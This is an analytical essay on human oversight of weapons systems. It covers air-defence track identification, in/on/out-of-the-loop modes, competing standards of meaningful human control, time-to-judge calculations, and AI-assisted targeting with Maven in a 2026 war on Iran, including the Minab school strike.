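# Human oversight of weapons systems when decision-makers watch events on screens they cannot understand

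## The person at the screen and the decision to use force

Human oversight of a weapons system means that people authorise, supervise or can halt the use of force while sensors and software do much of the finding and tracking of targets. It includes air defence, where crews fire at aircraft and missiles they rarely see directly, and nuclear warning, where officers judge whether satellites and radars have detected a real attack. More recently, it has included AI-assisted targeting, where software sorts surveillance data and proposes people or buildings to strike. In all these settings, people follow events mainly through a human–machine interface, which consists of the screens, alarms and controls that present information and transmit commands. Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the interface is the operator's only sensory connection with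 a remotely operated weapon.

Governments and campaigners disagree about what the person must contribute, and above all about how much the person has to understand. One camp asks for meaningful human control, by which it means that the person has enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force, and not merely a formal role. United States policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can vary in amount and place with the weapon and its use. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that neither phrase has an agreed definition, and that American diplomats in 2016 described the American phrase as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment.

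### From radar return to missile

In a hypothetical case, the radar of an air-defence battery guarding a port picks up an object 60 nautical miles away. A new symbol, numbered 0417, appears on the operator's screen.

That symbol is a track, the symbol and data that a sensor system uses to represent one object on a display. The radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes, and software joins the echoes from successive sweeps into a moving mark with a position, course, speed and height. Track 0417 is at 22,000 feet, flying at 360 knots straight towards the port. The operator does not see how strong the echoes were, or how certain it is that they came from the same object. One symbol can also stand for several aircraft. Under *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US military standard for display symbols, a double outline means two or more aircraft flying close together at similar speeds. Sometimes a track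 appears when there is no object. The engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system.

Next comes identification. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US doctrine for this work, the word covers both the process of working out whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile and the label that results. A logic tree sorts each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The evidence behind the label can differ a great deal:

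- Positive identification rests on something physical, such as a visual sighting, the object's radar characteristics or a coded reply from its transponder.
- Procedural identification rests on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the assigned corridor, height and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it.
- Formation assessment extends the label of one aircraft to others flying with it, a method the Joint Chiefs themselves gloss as "guilt by association".

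All of these can lead to the same word on the screen. Track 0417 has sent no coded reply and is flying four miles outside the civil air corridor, so the local rules allow the label "hostile". An operator cannot tell from that word that it is based only on the missing reply and the aircraft's position.

Some systems, including Patriot and Aegis-equipped warships, have software that can assign the label without a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept this as a way to keep up in a crowded sky, but warn that it risks mistaken identity, fire on friendly forces or civilians, and accidental protection for an enemy. Their doctrine calls for combat identification before anyone fires, meaning a characterisation of the object accurate enough to support the decision to engage. The Joint Chiefs reissued the doctrine in April 2023. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair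 Operations* lists only one change to that definition, which is "achieving" in place of "attaining".

The software then ranks the threats and recommends a response. Track 0417 moves to the top of the list and its outline turns from dashed to solid. Under the display standard, a solid outline marks any hostile or unknown track that the weapon can now engage. The change means only that the weapon can now reach the track, so an airliner labelled "unknown" gets the same solid outline as a bomber. The ranking omits information the software was not built to take in, such as a flight timetable, a storm over the corridor or a telephone call from civil air traffic control. In Hawley's breakdown of a Patriot engagement, the radar detects and classifies the object, while the humans supply outside information and context.

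American doctrine separates the authority to label a track, the authority to commit, and the authority to engage. Commit authority allows a commander to order a unit to prepare, for instance by tracking and targeting the object. Engagement authority is the permission to fire, and it remains separate from commit authority even when one unit holds both.

A machine's settings can remove that separation. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. When the false missile track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires, so the command had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley writes that the officer had either not known this or forgotten it.

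The person who approves an attack may also be looking at a different screen from the person who has the data. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people, the captain was probably watching large displays that did not show the aircraft's speed or altitude. The radar operators had those figures and may or may not have passed them on, according to The Christian Science Monitor's report on the inquiry, *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*.

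After launch, a Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight. An operator watching track 0417 would see two symbols converge and one or both disappear, but would not see what the missile had struck. In the Iraqi case, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile that did not exist and homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

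### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the person's place in this chain in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an engagement once the weapon is active. A landmine is the clearest example of this last type.

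Patriot offers the first two arrangements on one machine. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. An operator who does nothing, through doubt or distraction, therefore prevents the shot only in semi-automatic mode. The labels describe a mode of use more than a piece of equipment. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes the same criticism of the Pentagon's categories, because many existing weapons, such as systems that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, fit several of them depending on the mode.

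A person can be in the loop for one function of a weapons system and out of it for another. If software identifies a track and a person authorises the shot, that person is in the loop for firing but not for identification. They decide whether to fire, but they rely on an identification that no person has examined.

Even senior officers can misstate the rules. In 2021 a US Army colonel working on counter-drone systems said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls that simply wrong.

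An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The Pentagon's definition covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a UN expert group agreed on similar wording for lethal systems in 2026. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that this common definition includes weapons that armies have had for decades, such as missile interceptors, landmines and missiles that home on radar emissions. The Pentagon's definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human "on the loop" can still be autonomous.

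A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. It need not involve AI. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed qualifies. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe how militaries can use such tools at every stage of targeting, from finding and analysing a target to vetting and approving it. They keep the word "support" because it is the common term, but warn that it assumes the software helps people decide, when in many instances it appears to diminish their role.

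In principle, the two are distinguished by whether a person decides to act on the system's recommendation before force is used. The distinction becomes less clear when time passes between the decision and the strike. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is uncertain whether the commander's approval still covers what they hit.

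### Perceiving, understanding, foreseeing

The value of having a person in the loop depends on what that person knows. The standard account of this knowledge comes from Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Endsley calls it situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Puscas illustrates these three levels with a tactical commander, who first perceives the location, type and capabilities of the forces in an area. The commander then understands how the arrival of a certain number of enemy aircraft affects the mission, and finally projects where and how those aircraft will attack, and so can choose a response.

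The operator watching track 0417 has the first level, as far as the screen can provide it, and can read the height, speed and heading correctly. But those numbers would fit either an airliner that has left its corridor to fly around a storm or a patrol aircraft measuring the port's position for a missile crew over the horizon. Nothing on the display distinguishes the two, so the operator lacks the second level.

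The third level then fails too, although the screen may seem to supply it. At 360 knots the aircraft covers six nautical miles a minute, and the software can draw a line ahead of the symbol with a countdown of ten minutes to the port. The countdown assumes that the pilot flies straight on. An airliner would turn back to its corridor once past the storm, whereas the patrol aircraft might turn and circle at a safe distance. An operator who does not know which aircraft it is cannot foresee the turn and will not know what it means when it happens.

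Operators can misread accurate data. On the *Vincennes*, a watchstander reported that the airliner was losing height. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report, when the aircraft was in fact above 13,000 feet and climbing. In an endorsement to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wrote that the ship's sensors had collected accurate data. The chairman also asked the Navy to consider adding altitude information such as "ascending" or "descending" to the large display. This would have spared the crew from working out a trend from changing digits during a gunfight, though it would not have told them why the aircraft was climbing.

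### False alarms, missed attacks and misplaced trust

A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. A missed attack is a real attack that the sensors or crew fail to report, or that the decision-maker does not believe. With given sensors, a commander can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a commander facing many simultaneous aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction, may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that none gets through. When there is little sign of hostile activity and airliners are overhead, a commander has good reason to require stronger identification and accept a greater risk of missing an attack.

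The person at the screen can add to either error, false alarms or missed attacks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is right. Either tendency can cause either error. For example, an operator who accepts a wrong "friendly" label misses an attack, and one who overrides a correct "friendly" label may shoot down an ally. Puscas says the aim is calibration, which means that a person's trust in the automation matches what the automation can do. Even Hawley, a severe critic of the Army's faith in Patriot, thinks that operators who hold the system back too tightly could be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack.

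### The attacker's three duties

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places three duties on anyone who attacks. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions counts defensive fire as an attack too. The duty of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians where they can, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

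To meet these duties for track 0417, the crew must find out whether the aircraft is military, who is aboard, who lives where the debris would fall, and whether there is still time for a radio call on the emergency frequency. They cannot learn any of this from the symbol on the screen.

### Deciding or only watching

For years, American air-defence systems have had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley reports that nobody clearly defined the requirement, and that officials would say it was met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Hawley thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

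A person with full authority and a working control can still lack the time and accurate information needed to decide well. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and was given a wrong report of the aircraft's altitude. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs judged the decision to fire reasonable, given what the captain believed at the time. That judgement concerns the captain's conduct. Even if it is right, the ship's arrangements may not have given the captain a fair chance to find out that the aircraft was an airliner.

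The person watching track 0417 is deciding whether to use force only if facts about the aircraft can, through that person, change what the weapon does. Anyone who sets up or inspects such a post can ask: if track 0417 were an airliner, how would the operator find out, how many seconds would be left, and what could the operator then do to stop the missile?

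## Deciding what the person must understand

Suppose the battery guarding the port is in automatic mode. Its software has labelled track 0417 hostile and will fire unless the supervisor presses a halt key. The supervisor has the authority to press it, the key works, and there are several minutes left. But the display shows only the word "hostile", not the reasons for it.

Campaigners, lawyers, philosophers and defence analysts have been proposing standards of meaningful human control since 2013. They would disagree about this supervisor, partly because they have different kinds of understanding in mind.

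### The situation, the machine and the effects

A person at the screen may need to understand the situation: what the aircraft is, who is aboard, what its pilot is trying to do and what else is in the sky. They may also need to understand the machine: what the software counts as evidence, what information it cannot take in, where it tends to go wrong and what it will do next if nobody intervenes. And they may need to understand the likely effects of firing, including where the wreckage will land and what the defenders would gain.

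A person can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose air traffic control calls to say that 0417 is an airliner flying around a storm. The supervisor now understands the situation. But if they wrongly believe that the battery is waiting for their approval, they will do nothing, and the battery will fire. The American officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in Iraq in 2003 made this kind of mistake about the machine.

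The engineer who wrote the software knows exactly how a missing reply and a stray position lead it to label aircraft 0417 "hostile", but does not know whether the aircraft's transponder has failed or the pilot has switched it off. Someone who knew for certain that 0417 was an enemy patrol aircraft, and when the battery would fire, could still be unaware that a crowded ferry was about to pass under the point of interception.

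A supervisor who knows how the machine generally behaves may also not know what it has just done. For example, they may have learned in training that the "hostile" label is usually right and still not know what produced it this time. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, therefore sets two requirements for a weapon's designers. The first, which it calls interpretability, is that the operator gets enough humanly understandable information about the data the machine is processing. The second, explainability, is that the operator gets an account of why the machine is suggesting or about to take a course of action.

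The British campaign group Article 36, which put the phrase "meaningful human control" into circulation in 2013, asked for nearly all of this in a single list, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) reproduce in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Operators and planners should have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. A human must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

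The supervisor of 0417 is not told why the system picked out the track, and takes no positive action, because the battery fires if they do nothing. The post could satisfy only one of these requirements, accountability, since the log would show who was on duty. A court martial could follow, but it would not mean anyone had been in control.

### How much is enough

Nobody in this debate defends a person who sits in a room and presses a fire button whenever a light bulb comes on. A human has fired the weapon, as Horowitz and Scharre say of this example, but the control is far from meaningful. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the same intuition and break control into four elements:

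- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- A person acts while the information is still relevant, and there is some means of intervening in time.
- People answer for the result to a certain standard.

Each element comes in degrees, and Roff and Moyes regard the choice of where to draw the line as political. Applied to 0417, their scheme is better for identifying gaps in the supervisor's control than for judging whether that control is sufficient. The supervisor can intervene but lacks transparent technology and accurate information. The scheme does not settle whether the halt key makes up for those gaps, and Roff and Moyes admit that a sufficient level may be difficult to specify in detail.

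*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) is much stricter. Noel Sharkey, writing as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, begins with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, tend to believe what a computer suggests and ignore evidence that is missing. They may mistake people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or assume a man firing a rifle is an enemy when a look around would reveal the wolf hunting his goats. A supervisor could just as easily misread a silent aircraft that has left its corridor and is heading for the port, because the screen does not show the storm.

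To deliberate properly, Sharkey argues, a commander or operator needs:

- full contextual and situational awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack;
- the ability to perceive and react to changes since the planning;
- active mental participation in the attack;
- enough time to consider the nature of the target, whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental effects it may have;
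- a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

The supervisor of 0417 clearly has the last of these and may have some of the time required. Sharkey's list does not mention the machine's reasons, so printing "no reply, outside corridor" beside the symbol would not be enough to satisfy it, because the supervisor would still not know what the aircraft was.

Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to the word "full", which Sharkey's committee used in a 2014 statement. They write that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows only what sensors and computers supply, and may have seconds to decide. If meaningful control has hardly ever existed in war, the concept cannot show what is new about autonomy.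 This objection to "full" is fair, but it is weaker against the demand that someone be able to notice a change and react to it, because the supervisor of a battery can still react by pressing a key, while someone who has thrown a rock can do nothing more.

Horowitz and Scharre's standard has three requirements. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Designers, testers and trainers must have done the work that makes control effective. Operators may rely on other people's decisions, but not blindly. The standard is meant to fit existing practice, including the supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries had in 2015.

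Over a stretch of sea closed to civil flights, the supervisor of 0417 might understand enough. The commander's decision to switch to automatic could be informed enough that the supervisor would not need the reason behind every label. Next to a busy air corridor, the supervisor cannot judge whether the shot is lawful from the label "hostile" alone, and no other human has made that judgment for them.

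How much information the supervisor should have depends partly on what it is for. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see meaningful human control as a way of keeping weapons within existing law from "maximalists", who would prohibit any weapon that lacked such control, even if it could meet every existing rule. If the battery's labels were right in every test anyone could devise, people who cared only about lawful results could accept the supervisor's ignorance, but a maximalist would still object because no person would have judged whether to kill the people on board.

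Amoroso and Tamburrini share the maximalist's concern but think that no single level of control suits every weapon. They give human control three functions: to catch malfunctions before they harm civilians, to make it possible to hold someone responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They take Sharkey's five levels of control, reword the lowest two, and propose a default with exceptions that states would have to agree on internationally.

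| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers a target and starts the attack | The ideal | Default |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible exception, for example for targets chosen at the planning stage |
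| 4 | Software selects and attacks unless a person vetoes | Unacceptable | Possible exception for purely defensive systems |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

Sharkey rejects level 4 partly because the attack goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, which reverses the law's presumption in favour of protecting civilians in cases of doubt. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 4 under "if-then" rules that take account of the mission, the surroundings and the way the weapon works. Their examples of weapons that could operate at this level are the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, all used to defend against incoming shells and missiles. A weapon that loiters, learns or moves in a swarm would need more human control because it is harder to predict.

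The port's battery might therefore qualify for level 4 against rockets. The case is much weaker for 0417, which may be carrying passengers and is flying slowly enough for someone to make a telephone call. The missing reason weakens it further, because Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a weapon without interpretability and explainability is incompatible with meaningful human control. In a footnote they suggest a special regime for defences that must respond in a split second, perhaps with colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. That regime would not cover 0417, which is ten minutes from the port.

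The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only the person with the key. They build on "guidance control", a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI*, the theory requires that the mechanism behind an action recognise and respond to reasons for and against it, and that the agent own that mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these two conditions into tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing means one can follow the outcome back to at least one person who designs or uses the system, and who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

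The test for tracking is whether the battery would hold fire if 0417 were full of passengers. The software would not, because it has no input that indicates whether passengers are aboard. The supervisor might, but only if somebody phoned to say so. The system could still meet the tracing condition if a commander knew how the labels worked, knew that airliners flew nearby and chose automatic mode anyway, even if the supervisor understood nothing.

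### Judging before the weapon is active

If somebody other than the supervisor can do the understanding, there is a case for giving that job to people who have time to think. Designers and testers have months and mission planners may have days, and they can consult lawyers, engineers and intelligence staff. Armed forces already divide the work this way. A pilot who bombs a planned, fixed target may be carrying out a decision that commanders and lawyers made earlier. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage.

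Some would focus on an earlier stage. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* includes a proposal to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", and describes the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps and a flawed review had produced the wrong coordinates, and the guided bomb killed three Chinese journalists. More careful thought at the moment of release would probably not have saved them, because the coordinates were already wrong.

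Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent version of the argument in *Meaningful Human Command*. They point out that constant supervision slows down the side that insists on it and needs a constant communications link, which an enemy can attack. Many Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander sets out the purpose, limits and desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. The machine would act on its own within limits that people had tested and certified, and the commander would remain responsible.

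An order given before track 0417 appeared could have kept the battery from firing at it, whether or not the supervisor knew why the software called the track hostile. The commander might have let the battery fire automatically only at objects flying at missile speeds, and required a person to approve any shot at a slower track within ten miles of the civil corridor. This is the strongest argument for early judgement, because a limit set in calm conditions can protect an airliner more reliably than a puzzled supervisor can.

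Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message does not get through, so the vehicle starts the detour, and the commander approves it while it is under way.

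Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because the vehicle served the purpose of the order. But it also exceeded a limit when nobody could stop it. A commander can approve a detour afterwards, but not a missile launch. The story involves no decision to use force, yet they rely partly on it to conclude that principles such as shared understanding and disciplined initiative can apply to machines. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to achieve shared understanding between people and machines.

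Someone who decides early must also guess what the scene will look like later. The commander's ten-mile margin fails if a storm pushes the airliners twelve miles out, or if an airport closes and sends its traffic past the port. Roff and Moyes argue that the law requires human judgement for each attack at the tactical level, where somebody has current knowledge of the place and time, and that orders from higher headquarters are not enough. If planners stretch the word "attack" to cover a wide area and many hours, they have too little information to predict much.

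Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the Dutch approach for targets that planners know in advance and can map with reasonable certainty. They reject it for targets that turn up during the mission, especially among civilians. They also report that Britain's Royal Air Force reached a similar conclusion. An early version of its Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

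One weakness in the argument for judging each attack, as Roff and Moyes concede, is that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. A single attack can involve several shots at several objects. The commander's judgement at dusk is enough if a whole night of automatic operation counts as one attack, but if every missile is a separate attack, nobody made the required judgement for the one at 0417.

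A post can use both kinds of judgement without settling that question. An early decision remains sound as long as the facts behind it hold. The commander who switched the battery to automatic assumed, for instance, that airliners would keep within ten miles of the corridor and that friendly aircraft would answer the coded challenge. If the commander writes these assumptions down, the supervisor has the definite job of watching for signs that one has failed and stopping the battery if it has. The supervisor can do this without understanding all the software's workings, but must know what a label is based on. If the basis is "no reply, outside corridor", the supervisor knows which assumption to check and whom to ring.

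### Whether the technology leaves room for judgement

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz gives reasons to doubt that better information would put the supervisor in control. Schwarz argues that most of the debate treats a weapon as a tool and assumes that the user can be in charge. With AI-enabled weapons, the user becomes one element in a network of sensors, software and screens. That network shapes what people notice, how fast they must react and which actions seem reasonable.

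Schwarz draws on the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. To act as moral agents, people must see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the results and decide by a process that is their own. Opaque software keeps them from knowing enough, and its speed leaves them too little time to reflect. Because they habitually trust a computer's suggestions, those suggestions then determine the decision. One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army project to help vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can manually. A human still takes the final step, but at the machine's pace. On this view, even an explanation could mislead the supervisor of 0417, because "no reply, outside corridor" draws attention to the corridor and away from the weather.

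Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot is a problem for Schwarz's argument, though they were not answering her. Pilots have long relied on sensors and computers for everything they know about a distant target, and few people would say that they have lost control of their missiles. Schwarz could reply that a neural network can be opaque even to its programmers, in a way that older software is not. That is a good reply, but it limits her argument to opaque systems. The label on 0417 comes from a logic tree, and the supervisor does not know the reason for it because somebody left it off the display, where it would fit on one line.

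Some of the evidence also allows a more hopeful reading. Schwarz cites an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had chosen its training pictures to produce that flaw, so they could test whether explanations would help people spot a bad model, and the explanations did help. Schwarz also relies on Sharkey's account of automatic thinking, but Sharkey believes that a person choosing from a list of targets may be able to deliberate, given enough time and few distractions. If so, an operator's ability to deliberate depends on how the work is arranged as well as on the technology.

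Hepworth and colleagues say that worries about a responsibility gap overlook the chain of people who decide to build and deploy a weapon. Their argument doesn't address Schwarz's fear that it will become normal for people to be responsible for killings they were in no position to judge. This fear is hardest to dismiss when the software has learned its own rules and the crew has only seconds, because there may be no usable explanation to show or no time to read it.

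## Working out whether there is time to judge

A reason shown beside a symbol helps only if the supervisor has time to read it, question it and call someone. Whoever sets up the post can calculate beforehand whether there will be enough time. An air-defence crew has to judge one approaching object before firing becomes useless, while a staff using AI-assisted targeting has to divide a fixed number of working hours among all the targets the software recommends.

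### Seconds before one shot

In this invented example, a radar picks up an aircraft 60 km away, flying straight towards the battery at 250 metres a second. The crew must fire before it comes within 15 km, because a later shot would not stop it in time. The aircraft takes 180 seconds to cover the 45 km to that point.

The crew cannot spend all 180 seconds on judgement. If the radar and software need 60 seconds to form and label the track, and an order takes 30 seconds to reach the launcher, 90 are left:

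(60,000 m − 15,000 m) ÷ 250 m/s − 60 s − 30 s = 90 s

The aircraft is 45 km away when the label appears, and the crew must have decided by the time it is 22.5 km away.

The next job is to list the steps of judging and time each one. Suppose it takes 40 seconds to send a warning on the emergency frequency and wait for the pilot's answer. The crew can send two warnings and then has ten seconds to decide what silence means. There is time to ring civil air traffic control only if a second person does it simultaneously.

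| Aircraft's speed | Time to the firing line | Time left to judge | Warnings the crew can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 180 s | 90 s | 2 |
| 300 m/s | 150 s | 60 s | 1 |
| 375 m/s | 120 s | 30 s | 0 |
| 500 m/s | 90 s | 0 s | 0 |

Doubling the aircraft's speed halves the total time but leaves none for judgement, because the track and the order take as long as before. Late detection has nearly the same effect. If hills hide even the slowest aircraft in the table until it is 40 km away, the crew has ten seconds to judge.

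These figures assume that the weapon waits for approval. In automatic mode, the deadline is when the software fires, which may be much earlier than the last useful moment. If the supervisor sees the label when the aircraft is at 45 km and the battery launches at 40 km, the supervisor has 20 seconds to find a reason to press the halt key, plus the missile's flight time if the crew can still abort it. Switching from "in the loop" to "on the loop" can therefore remove most of the time a person has to judge.

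Track 0417, the slow aircraft approaching the port, is an easier case. With the same delays and a firing line ten nautical miles out, the supervisor has nearly seven minutes, which is enough for a telephone call. The same subtraction applies to a leader who hears of incoming nuclear missiles and has minutes to make a far larger decision. The result is always an upper limit on the time to judge, because the decision-maker may have other work. The captain of the *Vincennes*, for example, also had to direct a gunfight in the few minutes available.

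### Minutes for each target

In the second illustration, software at a headquarters recommends 1,000 targets a day. Twenty reviewers work 12 hours each, for a total of 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes. This allows 14.4 minutes for each target.

In that time a reviewer might open a recent image, compare the site with the list of places that forces must not strike, and estimate who is inside. If the software recommends 2,000 targets, the reviewer has 7.2 minutes for each, and if it recommends 5,000, less than three. Requiring two people to check every target independently halves the time unless the headquarters doubles its staff.

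Most targets get less time than the average, because some take much longer to judge. If 50 hard targets out of the 1,000 take two hours each, the other 950 get less than nine minutes each. Meals, handovers and a rush of recommendations at dawn reduce that time further.

It is often more useful to start with the time a proper check takes and work out how many targets the reviewers can handle. If a trial shows that a check takes 30 minutes, twenty reviewers can handle 480 of the 1,000 targets a day, and the other 520 must wait or get a worse check. In planned targeting, the side doing the reviewing usually controls the number of both targets and reviewers, so a commander can write 480 into the order as a daily limit. Air-defence crews cannot do this, because the attacker decides how fast the aircraft flies.

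### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built mainly by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before.

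The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), an average of about 340 a day. The first day was far more intense than this average. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* put the total after six days at just over 2,000, and roughly half of those strikes came on the first day.

The 20 reviewers assumed in the illustration would have had 14.4 minutes per target on the first day and about 42 over the whole period. These figures are illustrative because the published totals don't include how many people reviewed the targets or for how long. The totals also count strikes, but reviewers may have spent time on many recommendations they rejected. Officers may have examined fixed sites, such as a headquarters or radar station, weeks before the war. To measure review time, an inspector would need the reviewers'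 rosters, the number of recommendations and the time between opening and approving each file.

More is known about the stages that involve a person, because the Pentagon and Palantir have demonstrated them in public. Computer vision finds a possible target in live imagery and draws a yellow box around it. Analysts are responsible for checking the label. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

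A person can refuse at several points in this sequence, but each point involves a different question. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a building has not established what the building is for. A user comparing fuel and flying time is judging how to strike, and may assume that someone else has already judged whether to. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target before the order. Even if they all did, the number of approvals means little unless at least one person giving approval looked afresh at what the target was.

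Maven's main selling point is how few people it needs. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the system matched a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If each staff handled 1,000 targets a day and each person worked a 12-hour shift, the larger staff would have more than 24 hours of labour for each target and the smaller one about 14 minutes.

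Much of that labour went into collecting data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, says that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. But 3% of 24 hours is 43 minutes, three times what the smaller staff would have even if software did all the collecting. These numbers are rough, and Cukor gave his in an interview, but they are a reason to doubt CSIS's claim that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. The CSIS analysis offers no measurement to support that claim.

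### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, an air strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN investigation counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Other counts are higher, up to the 175 or more reported in March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

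Amnesty International concluded that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 other structures in an adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The school was once part of that compound. Amnesty believes the evidence points to a failure to take feasible precautions.

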